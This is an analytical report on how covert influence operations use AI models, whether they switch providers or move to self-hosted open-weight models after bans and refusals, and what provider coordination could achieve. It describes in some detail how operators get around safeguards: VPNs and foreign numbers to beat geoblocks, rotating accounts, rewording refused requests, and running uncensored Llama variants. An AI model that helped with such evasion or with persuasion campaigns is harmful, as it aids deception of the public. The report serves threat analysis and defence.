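# Industry coordination against AI misuse across closed and open-weight model providers

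## Who can see and stop an influence operation that uses AI

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them, as do exile movements, local political operators and advertising firms working for clients. These groups have long used fake social media accounts, front organisations and invented journalists. More recently, they have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to plan, write, translate and program. The companies that run these models limit misuse with safeguards such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. But an operator who runs into one company's safeguards can try another company's model, or download a model that no company oversees. Through industry coordination, companies try to address this problem by sharing information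 about operators and agreeing on common safeguards.

Concealment defines an influence operation, and its content may well be true. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, describes influence operations as "efforts to influence public or political debate and decision-making processes" that rely at least partly on covert activity. It keeps "disinformation" as a separate term for deliberately spreading false information. In 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that controlled a "Social Research Center" in Latin America. Much of what the center published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Such research could get past both fact-checkers and software that looks for AI-written text.

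### The stages of an operation, and where AI comes in

An influence operation has to plan its campaign, choose targets, produce content, run fake accounts, distribute the content and report back to whoever pays or commands it. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) describes operators already using AI to research topics, debug simple code and invent names and biographies for fake accounts, as well as to write posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of later practice, describing nine influence operations the company found on Claude.

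For planning, three accounts with ties to Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and systems of personas. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. For targeting, an Istanbul technology company sold access to a platform that combined census data, electoral data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. A network aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

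Influence operations can use AI to produce large volumes of content. A network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In Bangladesh, a single operator wrote a program that used Claude to produce fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 fabricated stories and 15 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the operator probably used those prompts with other companies' models. An operation may therefore depend on several models from the start, even if none has refused its requests.

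Running fake accounts is partly a software problem, which models are good at solving. The Malaysian platform managed more than a thousand fake accounts on X. It made each account behave like an ordinary user for a "warm-up" period before using it, and kept renewing the account's cookies and IP addresses. Operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

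Distribution seems to be the part of an influence operation that depends least on the AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operator with links to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. This is only one batch, but since the same model and prompt produced all the tweets, audience size is the most likely explanation for the difference in views. Anthropic likewise found that material had the widest genuine reach where state media carried it.

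Reporting to the client can be the most revealing stage of an influence operation. In the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A user with links to Chinese law enforcement similarly had ChatGPT polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". Such reports can describe a whole operation, including the parts carried out with other tools, so an investigator may learn more from one report than from many tweets. Operators may also exaggerate to impress a superior, and OpenAI could match only some of the claims in the "cyber special operations"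 reports to online activity.

### Three ways to get a model

How an operator gets the model determines whether any company can notice the influence operation. OpenAI and Anthropic offer ChatGPT and Claude as closed providers, meaning they run the models on their own servers and users can reach them only through accounts. Other developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. An operator can run such an open-weight model on their own machine or use a host, a company that stores open-weight models for download or runs them for customers.

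| Who can... | Account with a closed provider | Open-weight model that a host runs | Open-weight model on the operator's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse a request | The provider, through training and filters | The developer, through training; the host, if it adds filters | The developer, through training, until the operator removes the refusals |
| log use | The provider | The host, if it keeps logs | Only the operator |
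| ban the user | The provider | The host, from its own service | Nobody |
| update the model | The provider, for all users at once | The developer can publish a new version; the host decides whether to run it | The operator decides; the old copy keeps working |
| withdraw the model | The provider | The host, from its own service | Nobody |

A host has most of a closed provider's powers over its own customers, though a customer it bans may find the same model at another host. Some companies fit more than one category. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes weights and also runs its own chat service, where it can log activity and ban users as a closed provider can. When an operator runs the model on their own machine, the only remaining safeguard is any refusals the developer trained into the weights, and further training can remove those.

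Accounts are also a weaker barrier than they appear in the first column. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the Iranian operators got in using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. Other operators reached Claude through third-party services that masked their IP addresses. A provider can have a complete log of what these operators typed without knowing who they are or that several accounts belong to one person.

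Almost nothing is known about how many operators run models on their own machines, because nobody else holds a record of it. The Chinese user's status reports are one of the few public sources of evidence. They contain a claim that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, as part of a wider effort that relied on locally run models. OpenAI could not confirm the claim and learned of it only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

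People who worry about operators moving elsewhere often speak of "less restricted" models, which can mean three things. The model may refuse less, because its developer trained in fewer refusals or someone has removed them. The provider may monitor less, with nobody searching the logs for linked accounts, even though its model refuses the same requests as its rivals' models. Or there may be no provider, because the operator runs the weights on a private machine. These cases call for different remedies, because stricter training won't make a company search its logs, and providers can't monitor a model that an operator runs privately.

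For influence operations, weak monitoring is probably a bigger gap than weak refusals. Refusals catch the most blatant requests. Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic that wanted to draw security action against them, so the operator used anonymous sources instead. But most of the work looks harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. A model would probably struggle to refuse the first job and accept the second from the text alone. Someone has to look for the pattern across sessions and accounts that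 reveals the operator.

### Early sight, and where it ends

A model provider that looks for influence operations can see them at a different stage from other companies. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that operators most often used the company's models after acquiring internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before putting finished products online. Email and internet companies deal with operators before this stage, and social media platforms usually encounter an operation once its posts are circulating. A model provider may encounter it while someone is still drafting the personas.

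The provider can also see things that never become public. In the Central African case, Anthropic found employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with a scoring system for deciding which staff to keep. Elsewhere it found instructions to remove the names of state media from articles before republishing them, a change that readers could not detect from the finished article.

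Anthropic found some operations after outside tips. The tip about the Central African operation came from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, and the one about the Kenyan operation came from OpenAI. Anthropic also cannot directly see what happens to content after it leaves its systems, so it depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to find out. For example, the Malaysian operator's dashboard listed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but the numbers came from the operator's own software and Anthropic could not check them. A social media platform is better placed to check such numbers, but it does not have access to the prompts.

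Companies that each see only part of an influence operation can uncover more of it by sharing what they find. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed web domains that it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035. OpenAI used Microsoft's report to find related ChatGPT accounts, and discovered that the same people were producing posts for X and Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, then confirmed that the Instagram account they used belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly connected to STORM-2035 before.

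### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Investigators cannot give every operation the same attention, so they need a way to rank them. OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020, to sort operations into six categories by how far their material spreads. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation either reaches several communities on one platform or posts on several platforms without spreading beyond its original community. A Category Three operation spreads through several communities on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media carry the material, and in Category Five, celebrities or politicians amplify it. A Category Six operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or calls for violence.

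The Kenyan operation is at the bottom of the scale. Its tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and Anthropic rated it Category One because the tweets spread only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. Dark Clark is near the top, and Bot Mutiny reported that it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted.

Dark Clark's Category Five rating is poor evidence that AI helped the operation spread, because the rating covers the whole operation and ChatGPT was used mainly for paperwork. The scale also doesn't measure persuasion, since a politician may repeat a message without convincing anyone. Nimmo thought it impractical to measure changes of opinion while an operation is running and settled for measuring spread, which outsiders can observe.

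*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. For example, an operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three for its activity on social media because it could not confirm broad public attention or any effect on policy. The number of views on X is a poor measure of whether that testimony worked.

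### Where the evidence comes from

Most of these cases are public because the providers chose to publish them. OpenAI's series, which *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* continued in October 2026, began in early 2024 with a report on state-affiliated actors who had misused its models. The first report devoted to influence operations followed that May and covered five of them. OpenAI was following other technology companies in publishing such reports, and said it did so to promote information sharing. It credited years of detailed reporting by social media platforms and independent researchers with making its investigations possible. Anthropic began its own series in March 2025 with a report on a single influence-for-hire network.

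Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted that none of the five operations of May 2024 scored above Category Two. The Category Five operation of October 2026 may reflect a real increase, but it may also reflect which cases companies choose to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and do not represent typical misuse. The reports also cover only what happened on the companies' own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account for a company to ban and leaves no log for it to write up, so the public record has the least information about the kind of use that is hardest to control.

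One episode shows how little a single company can do. In October 2025, the user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account but could not stop the operator from using other tools. Each provider controls only its own model, while operators can choose among many, including open-weight models they can run themselves.

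## Finding out whether an operator has switched models

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT. The operators may have used another model instead, or they may have written the plan themselves. Anyone designing coordination among providers needs to know which is more common. If operators who lose one model tend to move to another, a ban passes the problem to the next company, and a warning to that company could be valuable. The warning comes late if operators already use several models side by side, and there is no company to warn if they run a model on their own machines.

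### Four patterns and the evidence for each

Switching means moving some or all of an operation's work from one model to another, for any reason. When investigators find that an operation has used more than one model, four patterns could explain it. The operator may have switched after a ban, or moved a task to another model after the first one refused it. The operator may use different models for different tasks, without any ban or refusal. Or the operator may have moved to a local model by choice, to save money, keep the work secret or have a model they can alter.

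| Pattern | Evidence that would establish it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after a ban | The same people on a second model, starting after the ban | They were already using the second model before the ban |
| Switch after a refusal | A logged refusal, and an identified second model that did the refused job | People did the job by hand |
| Different models for different tasks | Traces of both models in the same period, on separate parts of the work | A gradual move from one model to the other |
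| Free choice of a local model | Signs of a model on the operator's own machine, and a reason unconnected with a ban or refusal | A switch whose cause nobody recorded |

One provider knows when it banned or refused a user, and another knows when the same person first appeared on its service. Together those dates would settle most questions about a switch after a ban, but no public case includes both. Investigators therefore have to rely on inference, and it helps to grade cases as documented, probable or possible. A case is documented when someone with direct access to the evidence has identified both models, or at least both kinds of model, and the timing or reason that the pattern requires. It is probable when one of those pieces is inferred, and only possible when one is missing and another explanation fits about as well.

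### After a ban

The best public evidence of a switch after a ban concerns an operation that OpenAI named "A2Z". OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) reports that the operators used the company's models through the API, which lets a program send requests to a model directly. The models wrote biographies for fake personas, analysed other people's posts, and drafted and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI matched about 150 accounts on X and Facebook to the operation. Many of their comments praised Azerbaijan, but others dealt with cryptocurrencies, French politics or investment in the United Arab Emirates, and this mixture made OpenAI suspect that a commercial business ran the operation.

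OpenAI disrupted the operation in early June 2024. The social media accounts it had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some of them started again in late August, and a few of the new posts showed signs of AI writing. OpenAI's models had not produced those posts, so the operators were probably using another model by then, though OpenAI did not name one.

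Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 accounts, also on X and Facebook, for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies in the personas' voices and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic did not mention A2Z. In October 2025, OpenAI linked the two operations to the same actor and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting with making the connection possible.

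OpenAI did not publish the details it had matched, so outsiders have to take its word that the actor was the same. More importantly, neither company has said when the actor first used Claude. If that was before June 2024, the actor was using two providers in parallel and lost access to one of them. The long silence makes this less likely, because an operator with a second model ready would have had little reason to leave the accounts idle through three election periods. A switch after a ban is therefore probable, although the silence could have other explanations. OpenAI had also shared information with other companies, and a commercial operator may have lost a client.

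Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has made a broader claim. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, published by Axios in September 2026, reports him as saying that Anthropic had seen actors move to open-source models after its safeguards or enforcement caused too much friction. Klein is in a good position to know, and his statement is the most direct evidence that closed providers lose operators to open-weight models. But Axios paraphrased him and did not say how many actors had moved. "Safeguards or enforcement" could also cover both refusals and bans. Axios did not explain how Anthropic could tell where the actors went, which is hard to determine from the logs of the service they left.

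Axios's example of switching is a poor one. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number. Axios wrote that after Claude was cut off, the government "ultimately just deployed" the platform locally using other models. According to Anthropic, Claude helped to design and program the platform, but the platform itself ran on local models. Anthropic does not describe any work moving from Claude to a local model after the ban.

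In the Mali case, different models were used for different tasks. Local models may have been part of the design from the start. Anthropic does not say why they were used, but an intelligence service has an obvious reason to keep intercepted calls off a foreign company's servers. The ban ended the consultant's engineering help but left the finished platform running. A ban could have the same effect on an influence operation that uses a closed model to write its software and a local model to write its posts.

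### After a refusal

The Takaichi campaign has something that most suspected switches lack, which is a refusal with a date. In mid-October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, after Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI reports that the request already contained six lines of attack:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
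- criticising her stance on immigration, including through complaints from fake email accounts of foreign residents
- creating online pressure over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- stirring up anger over US tariffs
- spreading positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped for a while. The status report the user brought back at the end of the month covered the first five topics and left out Inner Mongolia.

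OpenAI then looked for the campaign online. The status report listed hashtags that the operators had launched, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found a small number of posts using that hashtag from late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and US tariffs. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons and labelled four as AI-generated. They did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

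Some other image model therefore probably contributed to the campaign. The user may also have switched to another model for planning after ChatGPT refused to help, but nobody has identified one. Officials may instead have finished the plan themselves, since the user had most of it before asking ChatGPT.

If the operators did use another model, it may have been one named in the user's own reports. These describe a wider programme of "cyber special operations" that used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documents, with an emphasis on open-weight models run locally. One monthly report lists YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images, and claims that teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm that claim, but said it had previously caught users in China seeking to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing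 emails, which makes the claim more believable.

Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence of a switch. Teams can experiment with a model without running the Takaichi campaign on it, and those that already had local models could have started using them without a refusal from ChatGPT. The user also kept returning to ChatGPT to edit reports, including the report on the campaign it had refused to plan, so at least one person in the programme still preferred it for paperwork.

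By the user's account, the programme was large but had limited reach. One report counted 300 operators in a single province, and others referred to similar teams elsewhere, with thousands of accounts between them. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments. The Takaichi campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but hardly anyone saw it. By late November, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI examined had more than four views, and the most popular Pixiv meme had 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

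### Different models for different tasks

Parallel use of several models is the easiest pattern to document, because a single provider can sometimes detect it without help from others. For example, an operator may ask one model to write a prompt for another. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several models.

The clearest case is "No Bell", which OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and social media posts about African politics, including one that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who does not seem to exist. OpenAI found that the user had asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini, Google's model. The user also asked ChatGPT to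 modify an image that appeared to come from Gemini, and the result became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. This documents the use of two models in one operation, but OpenAI had not yet banned the user and mentions no refusal that would explain the use of Gemini.

The operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news operation probably used another model alongside Claude. The operator's program had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts, which Claude could not have used itself, along with at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The operator turned the material into videos for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic did not trace any picture to a particular model, so the use of a second model is inferred only from the prompts.

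"Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024, used a more elaborate process. Its operators gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a video script. They split the script into two-sentence pieces, asked for a video prompt for each, and then had ChatGPT translate the whole script into French. The resulting videos appeared on TikTok and YouTube, where related clips featured an AI-generated newsreader that OpenAI's models do not seem to have made. OpenAI could not establish which service produced the clips, but here too the operators were probably using another AI service alongside ChatGPT.

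Stop News also shows how a provider could mistake a change of method for a switch to another model. When the operators returned to ChatGPT after the 2024 disruption, they asked for far fewer images than before. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, examined what the operation published and found that its use of AI-generated images had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI reported on it. A provider needs to see the published material to know that the image work had mostly shrunk. From its logs alone, it could reasonably suspect that the operators were now making the images with another company's model.

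Operators who split their work across models from different providers make detection harder for each provider. A provider that receives only a request for a picture of a newsreader has much less evidence of misuse than one that receives the script, a manager's instructions and the list of fake accounts.

### Choosing a local model

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is the most detailed public case of an influence operation running its own language model. This Russian network of fake news websites uses AI to rewrite articles from real outlets and publishes fabricated stories among them. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. By September 2025, Recorded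 Future had counted more than 300 sites that the network set up that year.

In 2024 researchers suspected CopyCop of using OpenAI's models. (Researchers have also measured how AI changed the output of DCWeekly, a site linked to the network.) By September 2025 Recorded Future considered it very likely that the network was running uncensored models, meaning models that someone has altered to stop them refusing, on its own servers. The company did not have access to those servers and worked from traces:

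- An article from February 2025 on a fake American news site still contained part of a model's reply to its instructions. The reply gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.
- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models.
- In an interview with French media, Dougan claimed to use self-hosted models. The footage showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.
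- In March 2025 a web domain tied to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with self-hosted models.

To identify the model, Recorded Future looked for a version of Llama that matched Dougan's description and the stated cutoff. It settled on a version with eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on modest hardware and has training data ending in March 2023. It then selected dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, the two most popular uncensored variants on Ollama and on Hugging Face, a site that stores open-weight models for download.

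The evidence for self-hosting is much stronger than the evidence for either variant. Several independent traces point to a local model, and The Washington Post had already reported on self-hosted servers in October 2024. The two variant names are best treated as candidates, because they depend on a guess that Dougan chose a popular one. Models' statements about their own cutoff dates are unreliable, as Recorded Future acknowledges, and the two dates differ by two months. Recorded Future also calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. The network may have made its own variant, since Dougan had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles with which to train a Western model further.

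The motive for the switch is not known. Dougan complained at the round table that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and that Western ones were biased. That would be a reason to want weights he could retrain, whether or not any company had banned the network. But bias and refusal are hard to separate here, because a model that won't write a slanted article may well seem biased to the person who asked for it. Someone who picks an uncensored variant has also probably run into refusals somewhere. Recorded Future's account of the change mentions no ban or specific refusal by OpenAI. Cost doesn't explain much either, as the GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers.

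CopyCop almost certainly used a local model. It may have chosen to do so freely, but the evidence fits about as well with a switch after other models refused its requests. Showing that the network moved away from OpenAI would also require firmer proof that it had used OpenAI's models.

The local model seems to have caused problems for CopyCop's operators. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the operators struggled to get articles in JSON, a structured format that their publishing software could read. One page contained a model's response that the text it had received was unclear, with a request for more context. These failures also gave investigators much of their evidence.

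### Operators who stay

Opening another account with the same provider is easier than switching models. Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it, as did people connected with two Iranian operations, the International Union of Virtual Media and STORM-2035, which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five banned accounts that wrote tweets and articles for outlets linked to the two operations. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator, who had already used 29 accounts, to try again. An operator may also return to one provider while using another. This seems to have happened in Kenya, where OpenAI's tip to Anthropic concerned repeat activity on OpenAI's own service.

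An operator can also respond to a refusal by rewording the request instead of switching models. When Claude objected to parts of the Malaysian election platform, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. In the Central African Republic, Claude flagged the political weighting in a system for scoring staff, so the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and carried on. Anthropic mentions no move to another model in either case. Rewording a request is surely less trouble than switching when an operator's files, instructions and software are already set up around one model.

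Some operators work around access blocks to use a closed model even when an open one is available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from there. They used it to write posts criticising American data centres and technology policy. Chinese open-weight models could have produced short comments of this kind with no VPN and no risk of a ban. OpenAI could not determine why the groups chose ChatGPT. They may have chosen it for its better colloquial English or out of habit. Their choice suggests that not every operator will move to an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough.

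### What the record leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that can see only their own users. OpenAI knew that A2Z had gone quiet, but it learned where the actor had gone only from Anthropic's report. If the actor had moved to a model on a private machine, there would have been no second report. Public cases are therefore bound to overstate how often operators return or move between closed providers, compared with how often they move to local models. Some companies also look beyond their own products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, covers misuse of non-Google tools as well as Gemini. But investigators looking for a privately run model must still rely on what its operator accidentally reveals.

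The publicly known cases of local model use are not a representative sample, because they probably come from operators who are careless or like attention. CopyCop's operators published their model's replies by mistake, and Dougan talked about the network's methods in public. A more careful operator could run the same software, delete those replies before publishing and leave nothing to find.

When a provider sees only part of an operation, people may have done the rest, and their work is easily mistaken for another model's. OpenAI mostly did not see the Dark Clark operators create campaign content with its models, but local employees appear to have written much of it. Another Russian operation, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, was built around a website of copied and misattributed academic work, and copying doesn't require AI.

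Operators' own statements need the same caution. The Chinese user was writing for superiors, and a claim to have tried the latest domestic models would have looked good in a monthly report. Dougan was asking for TASS's articles, so he had a reason to stress how poor the existing models were. An operator can also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted access to Claude while secretly sending its customers' requests to a different model.

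Providers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so saying that bad actors move to open-weight models does Anthropic no commercial harm. Without disbelieving Klein, a reader has reason to want to know how many cases the statement is based on.

### How common switching is

| Case | Pattern with the best support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A2Z | Switch after a ban, from OpenAI to Claude | Probable |
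| Takaichi campaign | Switch after a refusal, to an unidentified model | Possible |
| No Bell | Different models for different tasks | Documented |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Different models for different tasks | Probable |
| Stop News | Different models for different tasks | Probable |
| Mali (surveillance) | Different models for different tasks | Documented |
| CopyCop | Free choice of a local model | Possible |

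Nobody can calculate a rate of switching from these cases. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, counting every kind of misuse, and it singled out A2Z as a striking example of an actor moving between models. A rate of one in 40 would be meaningless, because OpenAI doesn't know what became of most of the others, and it published the A2Z connection only because a competitor happened to describe the same actor in enough detail.

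Using several models at once is probably common among the operations that providers catch. It accounts for most of the better-supported cases, and OpenAI reports it as a growing trend. Some operators do seem to switch models after a ban, given A2Z and Klein's statement, but they could be anywhere from a handful to a large share of those banned. No public case documents every step of a switch after a refusal. At least one well-funded network runs local models, and the number of operators who do so is almost certainly higher than the public record suggests.

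A better estimate would require providers to follow up on the actors they ban. Two companies that both banned the same actor could compare the date of the first ban with the date the actor first appeared on the other service. Even a few dozen such pairs would show whether bans tend to come before or after the second account. This method would still miss operators who left to run a model on their own hardware.

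## Estimating what coordination could gain

Providers have to decide whether to coordinate before anyone knows how many banned operators switch models. They can still work out what would have to be true for coordination to pay off, and check the evidence for each part. The case has four premises:

1. Operators who lose one model switch to another.
2. The substitute is good enough for what they want to do.
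3. AI adds something that matters to an influence operation.
4. Coordination removes substitutes or makes them more costly to use.

The case for coordination depends on all four conditions. If blocked operators gave up, for example, a ban by one company would be enough. Companies have a reason to coordinate because blocked operators can switch to good substitutes, but if the coalition can't restrict one of those substitutes, there is reason to expect little from coordinating.

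### Whether blocked operators switch

Few actual switches are documented, but the financial motive is easy to show. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated what propagandists pay to produce short social media posts. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a human-written post costs about $0.44 on average. An operator can instead have a model draft the posts and pay people only to check them. Musser assumed that checking is 2 to 10 times faster than writing, and found that a model starts to save money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, the operator saves about $3 million over 10 million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

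An operator who loses a model that saves this much has good reason to find another, but operators don't always do what would save them money. Musser points out that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed. An agency that rewards departments for their headcount may also not want to replace staff with a model. Some operators may also be "sticky", meaning unlikely to switch to a rival model. The groups in China that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, when they could have run a Chinese open-weight model, look sticky.

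Other operators return to the same model after being banned. Musser assumed that getting around a ban takes a user between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of $6.84 in wages. At that price, many will open a new account with the same provider, as Stop News did. Help from other companies does little to stop these operators until the provider can keep banned users from returning.

### Whether a substitute is good enough

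Writing persuasive propaganda doesn't require a very capable model. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein, Michael Tomz and three colleagues compared real covert propaganda with articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. One group of participants read only a short claim, such as that Western sanctions had led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, and about a quarter of them agreed with it. According to Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), agreement rose to 47 per cent among people who read the original propaganda and 43 per cent among those who read GPT-3's version. When the researchers edited the prompts and removed articles that didn't make the intended claim, agreement with GPT-3's version reached nearly 53 per cent. Any open-weight model that a propagandist would choose today is more capable than GPT-3.

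Larger models also have little advantage when the reader sees only one message. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages by 24 models, covering 10 political issues, on 25,982 US adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards its position. Two open-weight models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which can run on a good home computer, were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading closed models of the time. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both has little to gain from being larger. An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), reported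 that fine-tuning a raw model on 10,000 public examples made it as persuasive as a Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

A better model can make more difference in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, shifted opinions by about 6 points. The researchers then trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and had it pick from at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised Llama's effect to about 9 points, matching the August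 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer closed models were still more persuasive, with effects of 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

An operator could not easily copy this method. The researchers picked replies using a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a closed model, which they trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured how people's opinions changed. An operator shut out by closed providers would also need an open replacement for that model and a source of training data. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, though that might not matter to an influence operation.

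An operator seems to lose less by switching between closed providers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven closed models. In the first, chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, against 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The conversations took longer than the video, which may explain some of the difference. The best model depended partly on the prompt. With the better of two prompts for each model, and both issues combined, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 19.2 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 18.2, GPT-4.1 17.1 and Grok 4 15.6. An operator who lost Claude would therefore have kept between 81 and 95 per cent of its effect by switching to one of the others. In that experiment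 the models never refused, presumably because arguing for a policy is a legitimate task.

Small open-weight models can also keep up a fake persona. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested three of them on ordinary hardware, along with Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs inside the Chrome browser. Each model played eight political personas and answered 180 posts from a Reddit debating forum, once directly and once in reply to a counter-argument. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The models' median scores for staying in character were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of model explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation. An operator who lost one of these models could apparently continue with another.

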